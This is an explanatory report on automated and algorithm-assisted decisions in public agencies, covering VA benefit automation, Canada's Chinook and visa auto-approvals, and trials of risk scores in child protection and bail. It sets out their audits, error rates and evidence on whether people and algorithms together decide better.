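The VA reported that claims with a sheet took an average of 25 days, compared with 61 days for claims without one. Staff may have given the claims with a sheet priority, and the official in charge of quality sampling acknowledged that this could explain the faster processing. That advantage disappears once every claim goes through the same process.

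### Death benefits without a caseworker

The VA also pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. Since about 2020, software has granted some of these claims end to end. It reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, writes the decision, starts the payments and sends the letter. Claims that fail any rule go to staff, who handle them the traditional way.

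This software can therefore only grant. If nobody steps in, the survivor gets the money, whereas Anna Reyes got a refusal.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 grants from the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants it examined, but nearly all had a legal or procedural fault.

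| Fault | Grants affected, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation required at the time | 159 |
| Letter did not describe the evidence properly | 145 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 |
| Internal code sheet was in the wrong order | 134 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 |

Some of these faults hardly matter. The order of an internal sheet makes no difference to a widow, and human caseworkers often skipped the long explanation too. (The VA dropped that requirement in March 2025, the month the inspectors first presented their findings.)

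The missing findings are more serious. A finding in the survivor's favour, such as that military service caused the death, binds officials who later handle the claim unless it is clearly mistaken. A survivor who never learns of the finding can't easily hold them to it. The letters had a section for such findings, but it typically referred the reader to a generic attachment about the law. The VA replied that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements, arguing that the law sets no minimum number of findings and doesn't specify which document must contain them.

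The inspectors reported wrong payments in "at least" 2% of grants, totaling at least $2.7 million, and both figures are deliberately cautious lower limits. Their best estimates are 418 grants, about 5%, and $6.7 million. The sample contained only nine wrong payments, so the estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range of 124 to 713 grants. The dollar figures include both overpayments and underpayments. In some cases the software accepted a cause of death with no link to service or failed to verify that the claimant was eligible. In others it set the wrong start date or left out the extra payment for a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver.

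### A defect that someone reported in 2020

A VA analyst had reported the most common fault in April 2020. Automated decisions listed the death certificate but none of the other evidence. Officials closed the report the same month, reasoning that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the certificate, which together would satisfy the law. The inspectors later found the omission throughout their sample, and similar errors in another 20 decisions from September and October 2025.

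The VA's quality checks were unlikely to raise the issue again. For automated claims, staff used a separate checklist that covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. It did not cover the list of evidence or the findings in the survivor's favour, which staff had to check in traditional claims. The VA defended having two checklists by saying that the manual one is used to find "human variance", which software with fixed rules doesn't have.

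That's a reasonable argument for checking fewer automated decisions, but not for checking less of each one, because without variance a single mistaken rule puts the same mistake into every letter. The blood-pressure sheets got a perfect score for a similar reason. The VA again mostly checked whether the software had done what its designers specified, and paid too little attention to whether the specification was good enough.

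The VA agreed to revise the checklist by April 2026 and set October 2026 as its target for correcting the decisions and letters.

### What Congress had asked for

The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required the VA to give Congress a plan for modernising its claims systems. The plan had to describe how the VA would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. The VA sent its plan in 2023 and a supplement in 2024, but did not disclose in either document that software was granting some death benefits with no person involved.

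A week before the president signed the law, the VA's lawyers had advised that the word "should" made the principles aspirational and that the VA could keep paying certain survivor benefits automatically. The VA Office of Inspector General did not rule on that reading. It recommended that the VA ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with the law, and it was concerned that Congress did not know how the system worked.

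There is a good case for an exception here, because a rule against end-to-end automation mainly protects claimants from wrongful refusals, and this software can't refuse anyone. If a caseworker had to review every grant, grieving families would wait longer, mostly for a decision they would have received anyway. But a caseworker might also have noticed a missing supplement or an ineligible claimant, and Congress can't weigh the delay against these errors if the VA doesn't tell it that the system exists.

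### Faster claims and two accuracy figures

By 2026 the VA had turned its summary sheets into a broader tool called Automated Decision Support. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* describes a congressional hearing that April, where a senior official testified that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025. She added that accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years. A congressman replied that the VA's own accuracy figure for whole claims was 83%.

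Both figures can be right. A claim often covers several issues, such as a bad knee and hearing loss, and an error on any one of them makes the whole claim wrong. If each issue has a 94% chance of being decided correctly, a claim with three issues will be entirely correct about 83% of the time. The 94% figure is useful to a manager who wants to know which issues go wrong, but a veteran probably cares more about the 83%.

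Neither figure separates claims that used the tool from claims that didn't, so the hearing could not settle whether automation was causing errors. The 60 days saved isn't broken down this way either, so it could also come from changes in staffing or in the mix of claims.

The official told Congress that the AI "does not make any decisions", but she was describing the tool for caseworkers, not the software that grants death benefits. By her account, the caseworkers' tool now not only summarises but also works out whether a veteran served in the right place at the right time. Caseworkers then see on screen that this part of the test "has been satisfied". The tool therefore applies part of the legal test itself, though the caseworker still makes the award.

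The VA may go further. It expects generative AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication", which would presumably mean making a recommendation, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office.

### Chinook, a spreadsheet for visa officers

The best-known tool for preparing cases at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) is Chinook, a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet. A group of officers built it because the official case system took so long to load, and IRCC began using it in March 2018. Chinook copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from the official system so that an officer can see many applications at once.

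IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. People produce part of the summary. Officers supply the keywords that highlight a risk or an urgent reason to travel, such as a wedding. Balakrishnan's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (2021), which draws on court documents, reports that assistants can also add notes on an applicant's finances and travel history.

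IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18 to 30% in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020. It gives no matching figure for decision quality, although it says officers review applications as thoroughly as before.

Critics mostly object to the "notes generator", which lists possible reasons once an officer has decided to refuse an application. The officer ticks some, and the tool proposes wording for the refusal letter, which the officer can use or replace. This makes refusing quicker, and the applicant can no longer tell from the wording how closely anyone read the file. Abigail Ocran, a student from Ghana, received a letter that seemed to contradict itself. It treated the person paying for her studies, who was her uncle in Canada, as too remote a connection, then cited her family ties in Canada as a reason to doubt that she would leave. The Federal Court dismissed her challenge in 2022.

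It is hard to tell whether officers rely too much on the spreadsheet. IRCC told them to delete the spreadsheets every day, mainly to protect applicants' privacy. Officers copy their reasons and any risk flags into the official system, but not their working notes, and Chinook does not record whether an officer ever opened the full file. The VA's inspectors could identify the missing third reading because the summary sheet was still in the veteran's folder with the records it was supposed to summarise, but nobody can make that comparison once an officer has deleted a Chinook spreadsheet.

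The missing records also leave the biggest dispute about Chinook unresolved. Balakrishnan gives the share of study permit applications that IRCC refused:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 33% | 34% | 40% | 53% |

Ocran's lawyer blamed Chinook for the increase. Under cross-examination, the IRCC official did not answer whether it was the cause, on the advice of government counsel. The timing fits only loosely, because refusals barely rose in 2018, when officers started using the tool, and the largest jump came in the first year of the pandemic. Overseas applications for study permits had also more than tripled between 2011 and 2019, so the mix of applicants may have changed. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) confirms that using the tool was optional, so the obvious test is to compare officers who used it with officers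 who didn't. But the official could not tell the court how many officers were using it.

### Automatic approvals in Canada

IRCC's automated systems work separately from Chinook. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) dates them to 2018, when the department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. It extended this to all other countries in January 2022. The software approves the eligibility part of simple applications, such as those from some people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess applications that the software does not approve.

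For a few programmes, software can also give the final approval. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two: the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary measure for Ukrainians. As with the VA's death benefits, none of the systems can refuse an application, and they can't recommend a refusal either. Officers can overturn automatic decisions, according to IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023).

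IRCC recognises that an officer might still take the absence of an automatic approval as a bad sign. It trains officers not to, and points out that an application may not get one for harmless reasons, such as a missing detail or a child in the family. It also has a tool that looks for patterns of fraud, but the output does not go directly to the officers who decide. Most of the measures against automation bias described earlier help people resist the software's suggestions, but here IRCC tries to keep the suggestions away from them. It can't do so completely, because an officer who knows that simple applications get automatic approval can guess that the one on the screen wasn't simple.

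The department assesses its automated systems with a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and had published seven of these assessments by December 2023. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) gives both the overseas visitor visa system and a similar system for spouses an impact level of 2 out of 4. IRCC has also published a peer review of the visa system by Canada's National Research Council. IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) acknowledges that the review predates the government's directive on automated decisions and doesn't cover everything in it.

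Canada's rules don't require an assessment for a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision. IRCC promised one for Chinook anyway and expected to finish it in autumn 2023, but it still lists the assessment of its spreadsheet tool as in progress. The systems that can only approve applications have therefore had more formal scrutiny than the tool officers use when they refuse them. The VA, by contrast, had a weaker checklist for decisions that no caseworker had seen.

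IRCC's position on generative AI has a similar gap. The 2026 note rules out using it "in support of decision-making on client applications", but lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses. If these include summaries of application files, the two statements conflict, because a summary that an officer reads before deciding supports the decision.

### Who benefits from faster approvals?

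The main outside check on the automatic approvals is the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*, from October 2023. The auditors found that the average wait was 7.7 months for applications that software had found eligible and 9.5 months for those that officers had assessed. IRCC had finalised 67% of the software group and 51% of the officer group.

IRCC replied that applications needing an officer are harder and would take longer in any case. That's probably true, so the 1.8-month gap doesn't measure the software's effect. The software was supposed to free officers to work on the remaining applications, so that everyone would wait less. But the auditors' complaint was that IRCC had not moved staff to those applications or monitored whether their waiting times were falling. An audit official quoted on openparliament.ca (2023) added that the department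 had complied with the rules, especially on quality management of the tool.

Auditor General Karen Hogan told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that IRCC also did too little to monitor whether the software produced different results for different groups. Such differences are a real risk even if no rule mentions nationality. IRCC says an application may need an officer if it contains birth or marriage certificates from a region whose documents officers rarely see. People from those regions will get the fast route less often, even if their cases are simple. One member of parliament alleged that the tools had doubled the wait for Haitians. IRCC answered that the tools put no application on hold. It promised a monitoring report by January 2024 and, if extra staff could narrow the gap, a plan by April 2024.

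The audit figures measure waiting times but not whether the approvals were correct. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes routine checks that the results match those of a full human review, but the department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. An error rate for approvals, like the VA's for payments (nine wrong in 160), would be much more informative.

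### Finding the errors

The most common faults in the death-benefit grants recurred because they came from how the VA had set up the software. Anyone could have found them by comparing a few letters with the legal requirements, as the analyst did in 2020, but no manager was willing to act on the analyst's report. Wrong payments are harder to find because an investigator has to open the claim and look for facts that the software didn't consider.

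Errors in summaries varied from one veteran to the next. To find a missing blood-pressure reading, someone has to search the original records, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A caseworker in a hurry would therefore struggle to find the omission, but an auditor can because they have only a sample of 30 to check and no daily target.

Claimants can help find errors, but mostly when an error hurts them and they can see it. A veteran whose claim the VA refused too early has a reason to appeal. The veteran who got an increase because of a missing reading doesn't, and neither does a survivor who was overpaid. Software that can only grant claims is better for claimants, but it leaves the agency to find most of the costly errors itself. Refused visa applicants have a strong reason to look for errors but can't see the spreadsheet the officer used.

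The VA's two error rates, 27% for caseworkers with summary sheets and about 5% for automatic grants, don't show that the software does better alone. The 27% includes claims that caseworkers decided without a required exam, while the 5% counts only wrong payments. On legal and procedural faults, the automatic grants did about as badly as possible. The caseworkers also had to judge how severe a condition was, while the software kept only the claims that passed all its rules and left the harder ones to staff.

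The Canadian figures are also hard to compare, because Chinook's 18 to 30% is a gain in officers' efficiency, while the 7.7 and 9.5 months are how long applicants waited.

The VA could run a fair comparison without putting survivors at much risk. It would take death-benefit claims that the software is ready to grant and send a random half to caseworkers instead. The same assessors would check both halves with one checklist and count wrong payments, faulty letters and the days each family waited.

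## What happens when professionals are given a risk score as well as the file?

The VA's inspectors had no comparison group for the summary sheets, but researchers have compared professionals with and without a risk score in two randomised trials. Child-protection teams seem to have decided better with a score, while a judge decided about equally well either way.

### One number for a whole history

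A score condenses a file much further than a summary does. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a score used by a large Colorado county's Child Protective Services, which responds to reports of child abuse and neglect. The software codes a family's past contact with the agency as several hundred features, such as earlier reports about people in the household. The developers used about 500,000 past records to set the weight of each feature in a statistical model. The model drops features that add little and combines the rest to estimate the probability that the agency will move the child into foster care within two years. The software then converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20.

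The chance of foster care rises faster near the top of the scale. It is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. The model is fairly good at ranking children by risk. Between a child whom the agency later removed and one whom it didn't, the removed child has the higher predicted risk about 76% of the time.

A reader can compare a written summary with the file because the summary keeps some of the facts, but a risk score keeps none, so no page in the file can confirm or contradict it. Two children might both score 17, one because of last month's reports about the child's mother and the other because of old reports about a stepfather who has since moved out. However, the algorithm weighs hundreds of entries in the same way every time, which no social worker could do in a few minutes.

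A score also differs from a recommendation, because a score of 17 leaves open whether to investigate. The Colorado score does not take the current allegation into account, so a child with no history may get a low score even when the caller alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history may score 20 even when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

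### The Colorado trial

On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers discuss the new reports and decide which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could look up the children's scores for only one of them. Using the tool was voluntary, but the teams' notes record a score in 73% of the cases where they could have seen one. About 170 workers took part, and the analysis covers 4,681 children.

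The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. They chose six kinds of visit that other research has linked to maltreatment. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
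|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (such as emergencies) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The trial's best-known result is the 21% fall in injury admissions, or about three fewer admissions per 100 children. The data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. None of the six results is convincing alone, but all six are in the direction of less harm. When Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, it fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Other methods give similar results, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

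The improvement was largest for the children who came to the most harm. The share in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or roughly 20 children. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance either, so it deserves some caution.

The random assignment also had problems. The organisation that ran the software accidentally overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers dropped those children. Another 80 moved from the group without scores to the group with scores. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

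The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so it is unlikely that families had stopped taking children to hospital. The trial found no clear effect on new reports to the agency or on removals to foster care, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. Overall, the trial provides decent evidence that the score protected some children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

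### How a score can help teams that do not follow it

Teams with and without scores both investigated about 30% of children. More surprisingly, the investigation rate was roughly the same at every score, with or without the tool, even though higher scores predict more harm.

A team may have reasons not to follow the score. The current allegation often determines whether the agency must investigate. In the previous year, the agency had also already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might not have helped them much. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the team also has to consider how much an investigation would reduce that danger.

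Teams that saw the scores seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate, in ways that the score itself doesn't capture. The children they chose not to investigate had less harm in their later hospital records than the children that teams without scores chose not to investigate. The agency investigated neither group after that first report, so the difference reflects whom the teams picked. This result is statistically borderline (0.06 standard deviations, p about 0.07), but another measure is consistent with it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

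The benefit came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those where the team's notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", or where the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together the family's history, so they could think harder about the current report.

The discussion notes give this some support. With the score, teams were more likely to mention siblings or custody (63% of cases, compared with 59% without it) and to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (69%, compared with 65%). The changes are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. The screen also lists a score for every child in the report, so teams may have mentioned siblings more partly because they were reading the scores aloud.

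The researchers also express their explanation as a mathematical model. A team forms an impression of a child's risk, which is right on average but noisy. Its best estimate is then

estimate = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression,

where γ is the variance of real risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose the average risk is 4 and a particular child's is 8. If the noise varies as much as real risk does, γ is one half, and the team's estimate for such a child will average 6. If the score cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate averages 7.2. The team is then less likely to leave that child alone. The model shows how less noise could lead to the trial's results, but it assumes that the score reduces noise, which is the point in dispute.

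### Which explanations did the trial test?

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it can show that the arrangement as a whole helped but not which features were responsible. Grimon and Mills think it mattered that the score covered only history. The workers knew that it left out the current allegation, which they could see, so they had a clear reason to use their own judgement. But every team with a score got the same kind, so to test this explanation, researchers would have to give some teams a score that also took the allegation into account.

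They also think it helped that workers decided in teams, but the trial had no individual decision-makers to compare them with. Team size varied from day to day, and the score seemed to reduce some differences between groups of children more in larger teams. However, team sizes were not randomly assigned, and the overall benefit did not clearly depend on size.

The notes and the difficult cases give more support to the explanation about attention, though only indirectly. Perhaps any number on the screen would have prompted the teams to think about the family's history. Opening the tool can't by itself explain the benefit, because workers were supposed to check it for both groups. In about a tenth of the cases assigned a score, workers looked for the score but it was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the group without scores.

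### Did the score narrow the gaps between groups?

Without the score, hospital records showed more harm to some groups of children than to others. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score reduced these gaps by more than half.

| Group, compared with all other children | Children in the group | Gap in harm without the score (standard deviations) | Estimated change in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
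| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Children in families on food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | −55% | 0.17 |

These percentages are large, but none of the changes is statistically significant, and the figure for Black children is almost uninformative. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but the researchers have since traced this to their misuse of a statistics command. The data do make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps for Hispanic children, girls or poorer families, which is useful to know because critics fear that such tools widen such gaps.

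The researchers also looked at who gets investigated, since an investigation can distress a family. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score, perhaps because a low score corrected an exaggerated impression of risk. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children, and the change in the gap is not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance.

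### When the score on the screen was wrong

The Colorado scores worked as intended, but those in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not always do so. In August 2016, the county began giving its child-protection hotline staff a similar score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software sometimes calculated a score as if part of a family's record did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

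Allegheny's tool is partly a recommendation. If the predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family. Staff still often overrode the label, investigating 66% of the cases that carried it, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Staff did better when the score was too low, which is the more dangerous error for a child. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency opened a case for the family in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others. When the score was too high, staff corrected for it only at the top of the scale.

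This does not necessarily mean that staff noticed the errors. Someone who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the underestimated cases, because the call and the records would show the danger. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score called for the label, up from 58% before. Among these cases, the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was right or far too low. It is hard to see why the tool would have raised that rate if the displayed score made no difference. The safest conclusion is that wrong scores did not mislead experienced staff very much.

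De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, where the missing information was correct. Staff had also learned to decide without a score, a skill that people hired later might not have. The study could test neither explanation, because it looked back at an unplanned fault. But the first explanation fits the evidence on overseers. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who failed to spot bad estimates, had no information beyond what the algorithm used.

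### A judge who received recommendations

The result was less encouraging in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone without payment or demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's criminal history, plus their age, to separately score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Officials didn't have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

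*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial in which the judge saw the risk assessment in a random half of cases.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
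| Only the tool favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen them and 75% of the time when the judge had, so the recommendations had some influence. But they did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. Showing them only in the types of case where the researchers found they would help, mostly ones with several high scores, would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

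These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's separate final report. However, the lack of a clear improvement is typical of courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

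### The selective-labels problem

Measuring the judge's accuracy is hard because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which is called the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see whether a person released without payment misses court or commits a crime, but if the judge demands bail, they can't see what that person would have done if released without payment. An agency that calculates accuracy only from cases with known outcomes therefore leaves out everyone on whom the judge needlessly imposed bail.

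The same problem affects the Allegheny figures. Researchers know whether the agency opened a case only for families that staff investigated, so a high rate of opened cases among them doesn't show how many children in danger the staff missed. Hospital records reduce the problem in Colorado because they cover children whether or not the agency investigated. But they can't show what would have happened to a child if staff had made the opposite decision.

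Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem by using random assignment. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half of a trial, and the judge makes these decisions (the figures are invented):

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 590 |
| Released and got into trouble | 100 | 90 |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows | 300 | 320 |

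The recommendation has prevented ten mistaken releases, but it has also reduced by ten the number of people who were released and stayed out of trouble. Random assignment means that both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The ten missing from those released must therefore be among those who had to pay bail, which adds ten needless bail decisions. The total number of errors is unchanged, and we can work this out without knowing how many errors the judge made in either half.

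The researchers acknowledge that their method counts bail as correct whenever the person would have got into trouble after an unconditional release, even if bail did nothing to prevent the trouble.

### Could the scores have decided alone?

Neither trial had a group of cases decided by software alone, so both research teams had to estimate what results software alone would have produced.

In Dane County, researchers compared the judge's decisions with a rule that always follows the tool. When the tool recommends bail and the judge sets it, the missing outcomes count equally for both and cancel out. When only the tool recommends bail, the judge has released the person, so the outcome is known. Missing outcomes therefore affect the comparison only when the judge set bail against the tool's recommendation, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases. The researchers calculated the result as if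 all these people would have stayed out of trouble, and again as if none would have, to get an upper and a lower limit.

Even within these limits, the rule would clearly have imposed more needless bail than the judge did, particularly on people who weren't white. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also reports a test of Llama 3, a large language model that was already modest by the end of 2026. Given the same facts as the tool, it was also harsher than the judge. A stronger model with the full case file might do much better.

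For Colorado, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They applied it to the group whose teams had no scores and sorted the children into four sets:

- If the team and the rule would both investigate, the child's hospital records show the outcome.
- If neither would investigate, the records show the outcome too.
- If only the team investigated, the researchers assume that the child would have done no worse without the investigation. This favours the rule.
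- If only the rule would investigate, they subtract an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and repeat the calculation for a wide range of benefits.

Even by this estimate, which favors the rule, children did better when teams had the scores than they would have under the rule, unless an investigation has an implausibly large benefit. But the difference is small enough to be chance. Complementarity is therefore plausible in Colorado, but this comparison is not strong enough to support the paper's claim that people with the score would outperform automation. The rule is also a weak example of automation because it ignores the allegation. Software that read the current report might do better, although state law would still require some investigations regardless of the score.

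The estimate of which children the rule would have selected for investigation is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how much an investigation helps. The rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own.

They also considered making investigations compulsory at the highest scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate went on to suffer 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, so a compulsory rule might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1. The teams were already investigating many of the children the rule was meant to protect, though the evidence for this improvement is borderline (p = 0.07).

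### Why might the two trials differ?

Extra information may be necessary for a person to improve on an algorithm, but it evidently isn't enough, so it doesn't fully explain the Colorado result. The workers there knew the allegation, which the score did not include. But a judge at a bail hearing also learns things that a formula based on nine facts leaves out, and the recommendation still didn't help.

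The two tools may also have saved different amounts of work. A judge can take in nine facts about someone's record without help, but a social worker can't easily weigh several hundred entries about a family. This explanation would fit the finding that the Colorado score helped mostly in difficult cases, though neither trial tested it directly.

Another difference is that Dane County's tool produced a recommendation, which includes a judgement about how much risk to accept. If the judge gives more weight to avoiding needless bail than the formula does, the two will disagree even when they predict the same behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that, for missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable to the tool if one needless bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken release. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better. In Colorado, the teams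 received only a score and decided for themselves how much risk to accept. They could agree with its estimate of the danger and still decide that a visit would not help.

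## Do people and algorithms together decide better than either alone?

The Colorado child-protection teams seem to have decided better with a risk score than without one, but the trial couldn't show how well the score would have done alone. Researchers can compare a person using an algorithm against the person alone, the algorithm alone, or whichever of the two does better alone. The choice of comparison can change whether a result counts as a success, because the pair may do better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone.

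*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment where this happened. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. Some had to spot fake hotel reviews and others to identify birds in photographs. The screen layout, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
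|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Pair compared with the AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

Working with the AI improved people's performance more on the hotel reviews than on the birds. The gain on the hotel reviews was 14 points, but people and the AI together still did worse than the AI alone. Both tasks show augmentation, meaning that the combination did better than people alone. Only the bird task shows complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy", because the combination also did better than the AI alone.

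Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored better alone is slightly unfair to the pair. Even if the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the researcher then uses that lucky score as the standard. This matters when the two are close, but it can't explain why a pair does much worse than an AI that is clearly stronger than the person.

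### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 separate results. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores (the standard deviation).

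People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. This loss varied a lot with the task and with whether the person or the AI did better alone.

| Pair compared with the better of the two | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
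|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creating and choosing is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person picked one. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but three experiments are far too few to show whether dividing the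 task helps.

This limits what the analysis can show about algorithm-prepared summaries. The decision experiments mostly tested something like a recommendation, where the person has to choose between two finished answers. A caseworker who reads a summary of Anna Reyes's file has no competing answer to accept or reject. The summary may still change their decision, as summaries did for the medical students, but the −0.27 doesn't measure that effect.

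More surprisingly, when the person was stronger than the AI, the pair did better than either alone. If people had just blended their own answers with the AI's, the pair would always have performed somewhere between the two. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

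Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average, although researchers have done a lot of work on both.

Each of these averages combines very different experiments. When people and algorithms together are compared with the better of the two alone, almost 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Researchers also picked the tasks, often ones that suit an online experiment. A benefits agency therefore can't use the average of −0.23 to predict how its own caseworkers will do.

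### Did newer AI change the result?

Few of those experiments used generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

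The pattern is much the same for generative AI. People using it did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. For the other 91%, there is no way to tell whether the person improved on the AI's results or made them worse.

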